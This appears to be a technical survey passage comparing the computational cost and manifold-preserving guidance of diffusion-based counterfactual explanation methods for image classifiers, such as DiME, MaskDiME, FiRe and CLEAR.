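Retries are easy to overlook when estimating computation. DiME and MaskDiME try classification weights of 8, 10 and 15 in turn and stop when the label flips. If the label flipped for half the remaining images at each weight, the average image would need 1.75 attempts, and an estimate based on one attempt would be 43% too low. Guo and colleagues attribute part of MaskDiME's speed to needing fewer retries.

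### Three ways to get a clean image

The biggest differences between pixel-space methods come from how they make the clean image for the classifier.

DiME fully denoises the current state at every step after the first. It starts at noise level 60 and uses the original photograph as the first clean image. After the first step the state is at level 59, so making the next clean image takes 59 passes through the generator. The one after that takes 58, and so on down to 1, for a total of 1,770. The edit itself needs another 60 passes, which brings the total to 1,830. For a starting level $T$, the total is $T(T+1)/2$, which grows as $O(T^2)$. Starting at level 120 would take 7,260 passes.

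FastDiME and MaskDiME use the one-step estimate, which needs only the generator's noise prediction for the current state. The next denoising step can use the same prediction, so estimating the clean image adds almost no computation, and total computation grows as $O(T)$. MaskDiME also starts at level 60, so it needs 60 passes per attempt.

By this count, DiME should need 30.5 times as much computation as MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues measured a speedup of over 30 times for MaskDiME over DiME. The agreement is partly luck, because the methods also differ in retries and in work outside the generator, but it suggests that the repeated denoising accounts for most of DiME's running time.

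FiRe's single-pass generator is trained with a method called Pixel MeanFlow. FiRe updates the image at most 15 times, and each update takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator, for a maximum of 30 passes. Zeng and colleagues report that over 99% of successful edits stop within 10 updates, or 20 passes.

Each of the $I$ updates in ACE's adversarial attack runs $T$ denoising steps before the classifier, so Farid and colleagues give the method's computational complexity as $O(T\times I)$. With 5 denoising steps and 25 attack updates, for example, ACE would need 125 forward and 125 backward passes through the generator.

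The backward passes also take memory. To carry a gradient back through several denoising steps, the GPU (graphics processor) has to store the intermediate results of every step or recompute them. This is probably why ACE needs so much memory. Guo and colleagues found that MaskDiME's peak memory was about a tenth that of either ACE or RCSB, a method that restricts the edit to a fixed region.

### What the cheaper estimate does to the images

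Guo and colleagues also tested DiME's procedure with the one-step estimate as the only change. On CelebA smiles, the FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76 and the flip rate fell from 97.2% to 55.2%, because the classifier's gradient is less useful when it is computed from a poor image.

Two changes repaired most of this damage without adding steps. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% and lowered the FID to 15.94. Masks that confined the edit to the part of the face the classifier responds to then lowered the FID to 0.71. Some of that last improvement comes from pixels copied from the original image, so sFID is the fairer comparison. It was 3.29 for MaskDiME and 4.89 for DiME.

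FastDiME also uses the one-step estimate, with a simpler mask, and had an sFID of 6.13 and a flip rate of 99.0%. Its images are less realistic than DiME's, but their realism is far from collapsing. The figure of 95.76 therefore shows the effect of using a one-step estimate in a method whose settings suit an estimate that takes more compute, not the general effect of estimating in one step.

Cutting the number of steps can also reduce the share of labels that flip. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of FiRe's generator with a single guided update on CelebA-HQ smiles, and it flipped only 41.6% of the labels. The full method flipped 92.4% with a limit of 5 updates, 99.1% with 10 and 99.9% with 15. Raising the limit to 20 did not help further and made the FID slightly worse.

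CLEAR shows much the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues found that it flipped 90.1% of labels with 10 steps and 99.6% with 20. Going from 20 to 40 steps doubled the computation, but the flip rate barely changed, at 99.5%, and the images got worse, with the FID rising from 2.18 to 3.66.

The formula suggests that CLEAR could average fewer than 20 steps per image by running 10 steps on every image and then rerunning only the failures with 20. If nearly all the reruns flipped, the average would be about 12 steps per image, 40% fewer than with a fixed 20. The images that flipped in 10 steps would probably be a little less realistic, since the FID at that setting was 2.98.

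### Fewer numbers, but the same number of tokens

A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 values, 48 times as many as the 4,096 in its Stable Diffusion latent code. But a step in latent space does not necessarily take 48 times less computation than a step in pixel space.

In most current generators, the number of values in the image or latent code affects the amount of computation only in the first and last layers. These generators are transformers, which cut their input into square patches and turn each patch into a *token*, a vector of fixed width. A latent transformer with patches of 2 by 2 cells cuts the code's 32-by-32 grid into 256 tokens, and a pixel transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels also cuts the full image into 256 tokens. Each latent patch holds 16 numbers and each pixel patch holds 768, but the first layer converts both to the network's own width, which is 1,280 in the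 pixel model JiT-H. After that, the amount of computation depends on the number of tokens and the size of the network.

Large pixel patches did not work well until recently. Li and He traced the problem to what the network has to predict. Most diffusion models predict the noise or the velocity, which both contain random values for every pixel, too many for the network to carry through a token. A clean image is much more regular. Their small transformer, trained on 768-number patches, had an FID of 8.62 when it predicted the clean image, 97 when it predicted the velocity and 372 when it predicted the noise. On 64-by-64 images, where each patch held only 48 numbers, all three prediction targets worked about equally well.

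JiT ("just image transformers") made pixel-space generation competitive with latent-space generation on computing cost. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) describes JiT's transformer as similar in size and computing cost to its latent counterparts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, JiT-H has an FID (a measure of image quality, where lower is better) of 1.86, against 2.27 for the latent model DiT-XL/2. The best latent models still have lower FIDs, down to 1.13, though the model with that score relies on a separate pretrained image network. JiT also has an advantage for counterfactual search because its output is already an estimate of the clean image.

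### The decoder's share

*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) lists 119 GFLOPs for DiT-XL/2 and 182 for JiT-H. By those figures, DiT-XL/2, the latent model, appears to need about a third less computation, though JiT-H is also the larger network. According to a note in the table, DiT's parameter count includes the decoder, so a reader could easily assume that the 119 GFLOPs also include it.

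Li and He give the same figure of 119 GFLOPs and state that their counts leave out the tokenizer, meaning the encoder and decoder. In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows*, Lu, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) list the decoder separately, at 310 GFLOPs for a 256-by-256 image and 1,230 for a 512-by-512 one. They note that earlier studies often overlooked the decoder's computation.

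In ordinary generation, there was little reason to count the decoder's computation. DiT-XL/2 normally makes 500 generator passes per image, and one decoder pass adds about half a percent to their computation. But in guided generation, Lee and Lee point out, latent models need decoder passes at every guidance step, while pixel models need none. The gradient also has to pass back through the decoder, so $a_{\text{dec}}=2$.

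The table applies the formula to one guided step, using the compute figures listed by Lu and colleagues and by Li and He. It counts one forward pass through the generator and, for latent models, one forward and one backward pass through the decoder. It leaves out the classifier, which needs the same compute in both spaces. RAE is a newer latent autoencoder whose decoder needs less compute. All figures are in GFLOPs.

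| Generator | Space | Generator pass, 256×256 | Decoder pass, 256×256 | Guided step, 256×256 | Guided step, 512×512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-G | pixel | 1,120 | none | 1,120 | 1,983 |
| DiT-XL/2 | latent | 119 | 310 | 739 | 2,985 |
| DiT with RAE | latent | 146 | 106 | 358 | 1,458 |
| JiT-H | pixel | 182 | none | 182 | 183 |

At 256 by 256, a guided step with DiT-XL/2 takes a third less compute than one with the 2021 pixel model, rather than eight-ninths less, and four times as much as one with JiT-H. If the method also sends the gradient back through the generator, DiT-XL/2 takes 2.4 times as much compute as JiT-H (858 against 364), because the extra pass adds more compute for JiT-H.

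At 512 by 512, the latent model needs the most computation of the four. Its grid grows to 64 by 64, giving 1,024 tokens, and its decoder has to produce four times as many pixels. JiT-H doubles the side length of its patches and keeps 256 tokens, so its computation hardly changes. Larger patches reduce image quality somewhat. For the smallest JiT model, FID rises from 4.37 at 256 by 256 to 4.64 at 512 and 4.82 at 1,024.

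A better decoder would help latent methods more than a better generator would. RAE already halves the computation needed for a guided step at 256 by 256 pixels, although its decoder takes more memory to load because it has 415 million parameters, compared with 49 million for the standard decoder.

Some latent methods need even more computation for the decoder. Zeng and colleagues note in *CLEAR* that ECED, an earlier latent method, fine-tunes the decoder for each photograph so that the background stays unchanged. This fine-tuning cancels part of the speedup expected from working in latent space.

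Pixel MeanFlow's largest model generates a 256-by-256 image in one pass of 271 GFLOPs, with an FID of 2.22. This takes less computation than running the standard decoder once.

### Measured times

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. FiRe needs about 8 times fewer operations than MaskDiME but is only about 3 times faster. FiRe takes 1.28 PFLOPs (1.28 million billion operations) and 6.37 minutes to produce 1,000 CelebA explanations, or about 3.3 trillion operations a second. Data-centre GPUs can do many times that. Small batches and steps that must run in sequence probably leave much of the processor idle.

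The published timings come from four different set-ups.

| Source | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | RTX 3090 (24 GB), 256×256, largest batch that fits | LDCE (latent): 156 s for four images; DVCE (pixel): 210 s for four; ACE (pixel): 184 s for one |
| Guo and colleagues | V100 (32 GB), 128×128, batches of 5, 1,000 images | MaskDiME (pixel) over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME |
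| Zeng and colleagues, *FiRe* | GPU not named, 128×128, batches of 5, 1,000 images | FiRe (pixel): 6.37 minutes, about 3 times faster than MaskDiME |
| Zeng and colleagues, *CLEAR* | MI250X (64 GB), 256×256, batches of 3, 1,000 images | CLEAR (latent) 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58.1 times faster than DiME |

In 2023, Farid and colleagues found that their latent method, LDCE, was the fastest of those they timed. It took 39 seconds per image, compared with 52.5 for DVCE and 184 for ACE. ACE was slower partly because memory limits kept it from processing four images at once, as the others could. It was so slow that they compared against it only on a smaller ImageNet test. They also called slow generation the main limitation of LDCE.

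FiRe takes 6.37 minutes per 1,000 images, or 0.38 seconds per image, which is about a hundred times faster than LDCE. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because FiRe's images had a quarter as many pixels and the GPUs may have differed. Even so, the time needed to explain a few thousand images has fallen from more than a day to well under an hour.

CLEAR may be faster than MaskDiME because it takes fewer steps, rather than because it works in latent space. CLEAR takes 20 steps, and MaskDiME takes 60 per attempt. If the steps took equally long, CLEAR would be 3 times faster even if MaskDiME never retried, but it was measured to be only 2.5 times faster. Each CLEAR step therefore takes at least 1.2 times as long as a MaskDiME step on the same GPU and at the same resolution. Latent space may still help indirectly if it lets CLEAR work with fewer steps, but FiRe uses fewer than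 20 in pixel space.

*CLEAR* plots running time and peak memory on a chart, but its text gives only the speedups and describes the memory use as low. The decoder's computation is easier to estimate because CLEAR uses the standard Stable Diffusion autoencoder. Twenty forward and twenty backward passes, at 310 GFLOPs each, take 12.4 trillion operations per image, excluding the generator and the classifier. FiRe uses 1.28 trillion in total at 128 by 128 pixels. If that grew in proportion to the number of pixels, it would be about 5 trillion at 256 by 256, less than half of what CLEAR's decoder uses.

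This makes it likely that FiRe does less arithmetic than CLEAR, but it doesn't show which is faster. Neither paper compares the two methods, although the same research group wrote both. *FiRe* lists LDCE's image quality on CelebA-HQ but describes such methods as not directly comparable, because they rely on text or other information beyond the target classifier. That objection would not apply to CLEAR, which uses its generators without any prompt.

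The speedups over MaskDiME (3 times for FiRe, 2.5 for CLEAR) can't replace a direct test of FiRe against CLEAR, because the resolution and batch size both differ. The two papers report similar image quality on the same CelebA-HQ tasks under the same protocol. On smiles, FiRe has an FID of 1.98 and an sFID of 17.9, and CLEAR has 2.18 and 17.4. A fair speed test would run both methods on the same GPU at 256 by 256, and again at 512 by 512, where decoding should slow CLEAR the most.

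### Adding the cost of training

These timings leave out training. MaskDiME and CLEAR reuse generators that others trained and published. FiRe needs a new generator for each dataset, and the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four MI250X GPUs, or 81.6 GPU-hours. The generators for CelebA-HQ and the chest X-ray collection CheXpert took 48 and 34 GPU-hours.

The number of explanations that repays this is the training cost divided by the time saved on each one:

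$$n=\frac{\text{training time}}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}.$$

If MaskDiME is the old method and takes exactly three times FiRe's 6.37 minutes per 1,000 images, FiRe saves 12.74 minutes per 1,000. The 81.6 GPU-hours are 4,896 minutes, so FiRe breaks even after about 384,000 explanations, nearly twice the number of photographs in CelebA. This estimate also assumes that the timings used one GPU of the same kind as the training, that an hour on such a GPU always costs the same, and that MaskDiME's public weights are free.

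The break-even point is sensitive to the speedup. If FiRe were 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME instead of 3, it would break even at about 512,000 explanations. A user who cared only about elapsed time and had four idle GPUs would count 20.4 hours of training instead of 81.6 GPU-hours, and would break even at about 96,000. Compared with DiME, which takes 30 times as long as MaskDiME, FiRe would break even at 8,600.

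For a typical study of 1,000 images, MaskDiME would take about 19 minutes in total, while FiRe would take 6 minutes after 20 hours of training. FiRe's speed justifies the training time for someone who runs explanations continuously or tests many classifiers on the same kind of image. FiRe needs only one generator per dataset, whereas StylEx needs a new one for each classifier. Other users would have reason to choose FiRe only if they preferred its image quality.

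Public weights are also available only for some kinds of image. CLEAR's weights come from generators trained on faces and on ImageNet. Farid and colleagues warn that even large general-purpose diffusion models may do poorly on specialised images such as biomedical ones. A hospital that wants to explain an X-ray classifier would probably have to train a generator whichever method it chose, so FiRe's training would no longer be extra computation. With a latent method, it might also need to retrain the autoencoder if the public one blurred faint details that the classifier depends on.

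## Guiding the edit so that it stays on the data manifold

At each step of a guided edit, the generator pulls the noisy image towards realistic pictures and the target classifier pushes it towards the new label. Bayes' rule gives the ideal combination of the two:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability density of images at noise level $t$, and $y$ is the label the user wants. The generator supplies the *score*, $\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, which is its noise prediction multiplied by a negative number. The remaining term, the guidance, points towards noisy images that are more likely to end up with label $y$. Methods can only approximate the guidance, using the classifier's gradient on a clean image. Whether the edit stays near the data manifold depends largely on how they map that gradient back to the noisy image.

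The generator's pull towards the data manifold is weak while the image is mostly noise and strong near the end of denoising. Suppose real images fill a flat subspace of pixel space, and let $x_\perp$ be the component of the noisy image perpendicular to it. If the noise has variance $h$, the score contains the term $-x_\perp/h$, which pulls the image straight back towards the subspace. This term is about as large as $x_\perp$ at $h=0.9$ and 100 times as large as $x_\perp$ at $h=0.01$.

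Noise moves an image off the manifold, so a noisy image should be some distance from it. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) restates an earlier result that noisy images concentrate on a thin shell around a scaled copy of the manifold. The shell is $\sigma\sqrt{D-n}$ from that copy, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $D$ is the number of pixel coordinates and $n$ is the dimension of the manifold. For a 128-by-128 colour image with $\sigma=0.5$, that is about 111 units. Nearly all the noisy images used to train the generator lie on this shell. Strong guidance can move the image off the shell, where the generator's predictions are less reliable, including those that pull the image back to the manifold.

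### Adding the raw gradient

The simplest approach is to add the classifier's gradient directly to each denoising step. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analysed how this affects the finished samples. They assume that every data point has the form $x=Au$, where $u$ is a short vector of $d$ numbers and $A$ is a matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ perpendicular columns of unit length. The data then lie in a flat $d$-dimensional subspace, written $\mathrm{Span}(A)$.

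Their Proposition 1 considers the worst case, a linear objective $f(x)=g^\top x$ whose gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the data subspace, so moving within the subspace cannot raise the objective. If each step adds $g$ with a weight of at least $b_0$, the final samples deviate from the subspace by $Cg$ on average, with $C>e^{-5/2}b_0$, or about $0.08\,b_0$. The generator pulls samples back toward the subspace, which reduces the deviation but does not remove it.

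However, the proof depends on an unusual noise schedule. With time $s$ left to run, Guo and colleagues set the noise variance to $h=1-e^{-\sqrt{s}}$, which shrinks like $\sqrt{s}$ near the end. The total pull, summing $1/h$ over time, is then finite, so part of the deviation remains. But the reverse process they write down belongs to the schedule $h=1-e^{-s}$, where $h$ shrinks like $s$ and the total pull is infinite. With that schedule, an exact score and infinitely small steps, the average deviation would go to zero as long as the weight on $g$ stayed bounded.

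Real samplers, however, take a limited number of steps and use inexact scores. If a method adds guidance at the last step, no later step denoises it, so its off-manifold part stays in the final image. Guo and colleagues also ran a simulation with a trained network on 16-dimensional data in a 64-dimensional space, where the raw gradient left much larger off-subspace errors than their proposed alternative. In a toy example in *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), an external push at every step also carried samples from a mixture of Gaussians far from the original distribution. These experiments are better evidence against raw gradients than the proposition is.

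### Taking the gradient through the clean-image estimate

The alternative is to work out how a small change to the noisy image would change the classifier's score for the clean-image estimate. For Gaussian data and a linear objective, Guo and colleagues show that the exact guidance term has this form. They then use the same form for other data:

$$G(x_t)=-\beta(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(y-g^\top\hat{x}_t\big)^2.$$

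In this formula, $y$ is a target value for the objective, $\beta(t)$ sets the strength, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the ideal clean-image estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$. According to Theorem 1, $G(x_t)$ lies in $\mathrm{Span}(A)$ regardless of how the data are distributed within the subspace or which direction $g$ points.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $\alpha$ for $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the factor by which noising scales the clean image, so that $h=1-\alpha^2$. The estimate is then

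$$\hat{x}_t=\frac{x_t+h\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha}.$$

The off-subspace part of $x_t$ is $x_\perp$, and the off-subspace part of the score is $-x_\perp/h$. When the formula multiplies the score by $h$ and adds it to $x_t$, these cancel exactly. What remains depends on $x_t$ only through its $d$ subspace coordinates, $A^\top x_t$, and it lies in the subspace. The Jacobian of the estimate with respect to the noisy image therefore has the form $J=AMA^\top$ for some $d$-by-$d$ matrix $M$. By the chain rule, the guidance is a multiple of

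$$J^\top g=A\,M^\top A^\top g.$$

Multiplying by $A^\top$ removes the part of $g$ perpendicular to the subspace, and multiplying the result by $A$ gives an image-sized vector in the subspace.

Like the decoder in Section 2, the denoiser can suppress off-manifold directions. Shifting the noisy image by $J^\top g$ moves the clean-image estimate by about $JJ^\top g$, so a pixel-space diffusion model can do this without a latent code.

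### A worked example

Suppose each data point is $(U,0)$, where $U$ is a standard normal random variable, so the data manifold is the horizontal axis. If the objective's raw gradient is $(1,10)$, it is at about 84 degrees to the axis and would push samples almost straight off it.

Noising gives $x_t=(\alpha U+\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon_1,\ \sqrt{h}\,\epsilon_2)$. The second coordinate contains only noise, so the best estimate of its clean value is always 0. The first coordinate has variance $\alpha^2+h=1$, and the average of $U$ given that coordinate is $\alpha$ times its value. Hence

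$$\hat{x}_t=(\alpha\,x_{t,1},\,0),\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient taken through the estimate points along the axis. It shrinks as noise increases, from a length of 0.9 at $\alpha=0.9$ to 0.1 at $\alpha=0.1$, because a very noisy state contains little information about the finished picture.

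For Gaussian data, Guo and colleagues also give a formula for the distribution of the final samples. Suppose the user wants an objective value of 2.5 and accepts a spread around it with variance 0.25. The samples then centre on $(2,0)$ with a variance of 0.2, and all of them lie on the axis. The objective at that centre is only 2 because the generator also favours typical data. The shortest change from the origin that reaches 2.5 has a length of only 0.25, but it ends well off the axis, at about $(0.02,\,0.25)$, which makes it a toy example of an adversarial edit.

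The point $(2,0)$ is on the manifold, but it is two standard deviations from the centre of the data. Theorem 1 keeps guidance inside the subspace and puts no limit on how far it can push within it. Another of the paper's theorems does describe a limit. For a concave objective and a linear score network, repeated guidance brings the average sample close to the maximum of

$$f(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\bar\mu)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu),$$

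where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. The generator acts as a distance penalty, and the penalty is heaviest in directions where the data vary little. But it measures distance from the average training image. A counterfactual must stay close to one particular photograph, so it still needs its own distance term.

Guo and colleagues tried the method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an artificial objective, an image network whose final layer had random weights. As the objective rose, before levelling off, the pictures became more abstract and lost their realistic backgrounds.

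### Methods that skip the generator's Jacobian

The theorem does not cover DiME or MaskDiME, which divide the classifier's gradient by $\alpha$ instead of passing it back through the generator (Section 1). In the worked example this gives $(1,10)/\alpha$, which has the same direction as the raw gradient. To remove the gradient's off-manifold part, a method therefore has to pass the gradient back through the clean-image estimate to the noisy image, not just evaluate it on the estimate.

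The simulation described above is a fairly close test of this shortcut. Its "naive" guidance used the clean-image estimate to set the guidance strength, but its direction was always $g$ itself. FiRe instead sends the gradient back through its generator, which requires an extra pass. The same choice comes up in general image generation, where *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) gives one version of its algorithm that uses the full Jacobian and another that drops it to save memory.

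A method without the Jacobian can still get some protection from the denoising that follows each push. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) relies on this deliberately. It takes the raw gradient step first and then applies the denoiser, which it treats as an approximate projection onto the data. In the worked example, a raw step of size $\eta$ changes the noisy state by $(\eta,10\eta)$, and denoising turns this into a change of $(\alpha\eta,0)$ in the estimate, which removes the off-axis part without a backward pass. This probably explains much of why DiME works so well, since later steps partly denoise all but its last push. The protection lasts only as long as the network treats the off-manifold part of the push as noise, which it may not do for a regular pattern that builds up over many steps.

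### Curved manifolds and the theorem's other assumptions

The linear objective is the least restrictive of the theorem's assumptions. For a real classifier, $g$ can be replaced by the gradient at the clean-image estimate, because $J^\top$ maps any vector into the subspace. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) proves this for any differentiable objective when the denoiser is linear. The result covers the direction of a single correction and does not guarantee that a whole noisy trajectory behaves well. *Harpoon* (2026) also handles any differentiable loss, but for tabular data instead of images, assuming the manifold is nearly flat at small scales.

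The assumption of a flat subspace matters more, because the set of face photographs is curved. For example, averaging photographs of two faces in different poses gives a blur rather than a face. *How to Guide Your Flow* gives a version of the theorem for curved manifolds that applies to a *flow map*, a network that carries a noisy state directly to the end of its path. If the endpoint lies on a smooth manifold, the map's Jacobian removes the component of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold at that point.

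The usual clean-image estimate is an average over possible images, so on a curved manifold it falls slightly inside the curve, and its Jacobian doesn't remove off-manifold directions completely. How much it suppresses them follows from an identity that both *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) and *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) derive. In the notation used here, it is

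$$J=\frac{\alpha}{h}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid x_t).$$

The covariance describes how the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ differ from one another. Guidance through the estimate therefore changes the image mainly in the ways those clean images differ. If the noise has hidden the shape of the mouth but not the shape of the head, the classifier's gradient can change the mouth much more easily than the head.

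*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) derives the size of this covariance for a curved manifold at low noise, using the flow-matching scale, where $t=1$ is a clean image. The covariance across the manifold is about $(\sigma/t\tau)^2$ times the covariance along it, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\tau$ is a length no greater than the manifold's tightest radius of curvature. When $\sigma/t$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the off-manifold part of the gradient shrinks about a hundredfold relative to the rest. When the noise is comparable to $\tau$, the bound does not guarantee any suppression. So for curved data, the protection is good late in the process but doubtful early on, when the large features of the image form.

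### Errors in the estimate

The theorem also assumes an exact score, which a trained network only approximates. The ideal Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, because it is proportional to a covariance. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* tests a standard ImageNet denoiser for these properties and finds that it departs from them in ways that harm guided sampling. Without symmetry, $J^\top g$ can contain any pattern in the noisy image that the network's estimate is sensitive to, even one that doesn't occur in real images. The classifier's gradient then passes through a generator that has adversarial weaknesses of its own.

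The estimate itself may also be wrong, and Lee and Lee show that the size of this error depends on what the network predicts. On the flow-matching scale, where $x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$, a network that predicts the noise gives the estimate

$$\hat{x}_t=\frac{x_t-(1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta}{t}=x+\frac{1-t}{t}\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta).$$

The estimate multiplies any error in the noise prediction by $(1-t)/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 0. The same substitution gives a factor of $1-t$ for a network that predicts velocity and 1 for a network that predicts the clean image. Lee and Lee integrate these factors to add up the errors over all the guided steps, assuming for simplicity that the network's own error stays constant. The table evaluates their formulas for a run that starts near pure noise, at $t=0.05$, and one that starts at $t=0.6$, the level at which CLEAR begins its edits.

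| | Predicts noise | Predicts velocity | Predicts clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor at $t=0.05$ | 19 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Factor at $t=0.6$ | 0.67 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total from $t=0.05$ to the end | 2.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Total from $t=0.6$ to the end | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Predicting the noise is clearly the worst choice near pure noise. From $t=0.6$ onwards, the clean-image predictor has the largest factor. Counterfactual methods start from a partly noised photograph, so they skip the stage where noise prediction works worst.

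Clean-image prediction can still be more accurate, because these factors multiply errors of different sizes. Noise varies in all $D$ coordinates and clean images in only about $d$ directions, so Lee and Lee argue that the prediction errors should scale with $\sqrt{D}$ and $\sqrt{d}$ respectively. Taking $d$ as 26 to 43 for ImageNet and $D$ as 196,608, they put the error of noise prediction at 68 to 87 times that of clean-image prediction. This estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, and assumes that the errors spread evenly in all directions. But for an edit that starts at $t=0.6$, clean-image prediction needs an error only about 4 times smaller to beat noise prediction, or 5 times smaller to beat velocity prediction.

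### The crossed-lines experiment

To isolate the effect of the prediction target, Lee and Lee trained small networks on data with a known manifold. The data are 12,000 points scattered closely around two crossed lines in a plane, with one class on each line. A fixed rotation places the plane inside a space of 2 to 512 dimensions. For each dimension, they trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted, then guided 10,000 samples towards one of the lines using the gradient of a separate classifier. They took this gradient through the clean-image estimate. They counted a sample as on the manifold if its distance from its line was within the limit that 95% of the real points meet. The table gives the percentage of samples on the manifold.

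| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Velocity | 96.2 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Clean image | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |

Real points would score 95% by construction, so the clean-image network's 93.3% at 512 dimensions is about as good as real data. Its scores near 100% mean that the samples lie closer to the line than real points do. With two half-circles instead of the lines, the order at 512 dimensions was the same, with scores of 0% for noise, 11.2% for velocity and 85.8% for the clean image.

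The differences are large enough to be meaningful despite some flaws in the test. Each result comes from one random seed, which may be why the clean-image network dips to 72.4% at 128 dimensions and then recovers. More seriously, Lee and Lee project each sample onto the original plane before measuring its distance from the line. At 512 dimensions, this ignores any deviation in the other 510. A sample with a lot of noise in those dimensions could still pass, so the rates are upper limits.

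The published rates are also all for guided samples, so they do not separate damage caused by guidance from failure of the generator itself. At 512 dimensions, the classifier assigned only 57% of the noise-predicting network's samples to the target class, barely better than chance. If guidance had driven samples off the manifold by exploiting the classifier, that share should have been much higher. It seems more likely that the network itself failed, much as Li and He's noise-predicting transformer did on large patches without an outside classifier (Section 3).

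### Does the prediction target matter more than the space?

Lee and Lee conclude from their work on real images that the prediction target, rather than the choice of pixel or latent space, mainly determines how well a generator withstands guidance. They compare DiT and SiT, latent models that predict noise and velocity, with PixelFlow and JiT, pixel models that predict velocity and the clean image. Their main measure is guided-class FID, which compares guided pictures of bird species with real bird photographs. (The section on checking for off-manifold edits covers this measure and the bird benchmark.)

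DiT and SiT are the most closely matched pair, with the same architecture, number of parameters, training data and latent space, though their samplers differ. At each model's best guidance strength, SiT's guided-class FID was 2.3 points lower than DiT's. But it was already 1.2 points lower before the classifier had any influence, so only about half of the gap comes from guidance. DiT's FID was still improving at the strongest guidance tested, so its best value may be lower than the one measured.

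The pixel-space pair shows a bigger difference, with JiT-H 3.1 points better than PixelFlow before guidance and 5.6 points better at its best. PixelFlow also got much worse under strong guidance, while JiT-H got only slightly worse at the strongest setting. However, these models differ in more than their targets. PixelFlow builds a picture in a cascade of four stages, uses about 16 times as much computation as one JiT-H pass, and has 677 million parameters to JiT-H's 953 million. Size alone doesn't explain JiT's lead, because JiT-B, with 131 million parameters, also beat every non-JiT model.

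SiT works in latent space and PixelFlow in pixel space, but both predict velocity, so comparing them gives an estimate of the effect of the space. SiT was 2.5 points better before guidance and 1.8 points better at its best with guidance. On these numbers, the prediction target matters more than the space, but only by a few points, and there was one seed per setting and several other differences between the models.

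The comparison also lacks a latent model that predicts the clean image, so it can't show whether JiT does well because of its target alone or because of its target and pixel space together. Lee and Lee reply that the differences between the models follow from their targets, since noise prediction works poorly in pixel space and so has to use a latent code. That is a reasonable defence of their advice to use clean-image predictors, but a weaker one of the claim that the space matters less, because it implies that the space determines whether noise prediction works at all. By their own scaling argument, cutting $D$ from 196,608 to the 4,096 numbers of a latent code would reduce noise prediction's disadvantage from 68–87 times to about 10–13 times, if $d$ stayed the same.

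There is good reason to prefer a clean-image predictor for counterfactual images in pixel space. The case is weaker in latent space, especially for edits that start from a moderately noisy photograph. All the experiments here generate images from pure noise rather than editing existing ones.

### Other ways to keep guidance on the manifold

Several other methods from general image generation explicitly correct the guidance, each using a different approximation of the manifold. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD, 2024) uses an autoencoder. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (Esmati, Hyung and colleagues, 2026) describes MPGD as applying the guidance to the clean-image estimate and restricting the change to images the autoencoder can produce. This assumes that the autoencoder can produce realistic images and almost no others. The autoencoders in latent diffusion models probably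 do not meet this condition (Section 2). Guo and colleagues add that a suitable autoencoder is often unavailable, and Lee and Lee point out that the MPGD paper, despite its title, reports no measure of distance from the manifold.

Another approach estimates the manifold's local directions from real examples. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) do this in *ManifoldGD* to generate small training sets for classifiers. They encode real images with an autoencoder, add noise to match the current step, and find the nearest neighbours of the image being generated. They take the directions in which these neighbours vary most as the tangent space and remove any guidance outside it. The method assumes that the manifold is nearly flat across the neighbourhood and that the neighbours cover all the permissible changes. With $K$ neighbours, at most $K-1$ directions survive. Roy and colleagues warn that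 strict projection can over-smooth the results by ruling out valid parts of the manifold. This would be a serious fault in a counterfactual, because the projection could delete the feature the classifier relies on if few of the neighbours had it.

Some methods dampen the off-manifold part of the guidance instead of removing it. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* keeps each correction within a tube around the estimated manifold and sets the tube's width according to the noise level. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) changes how the sampler measures distance to penalize off-manifold movement more heavily. Both restrict useful edits less than strict projection does, but they still depend on a good local estimate of the manifold's shape.

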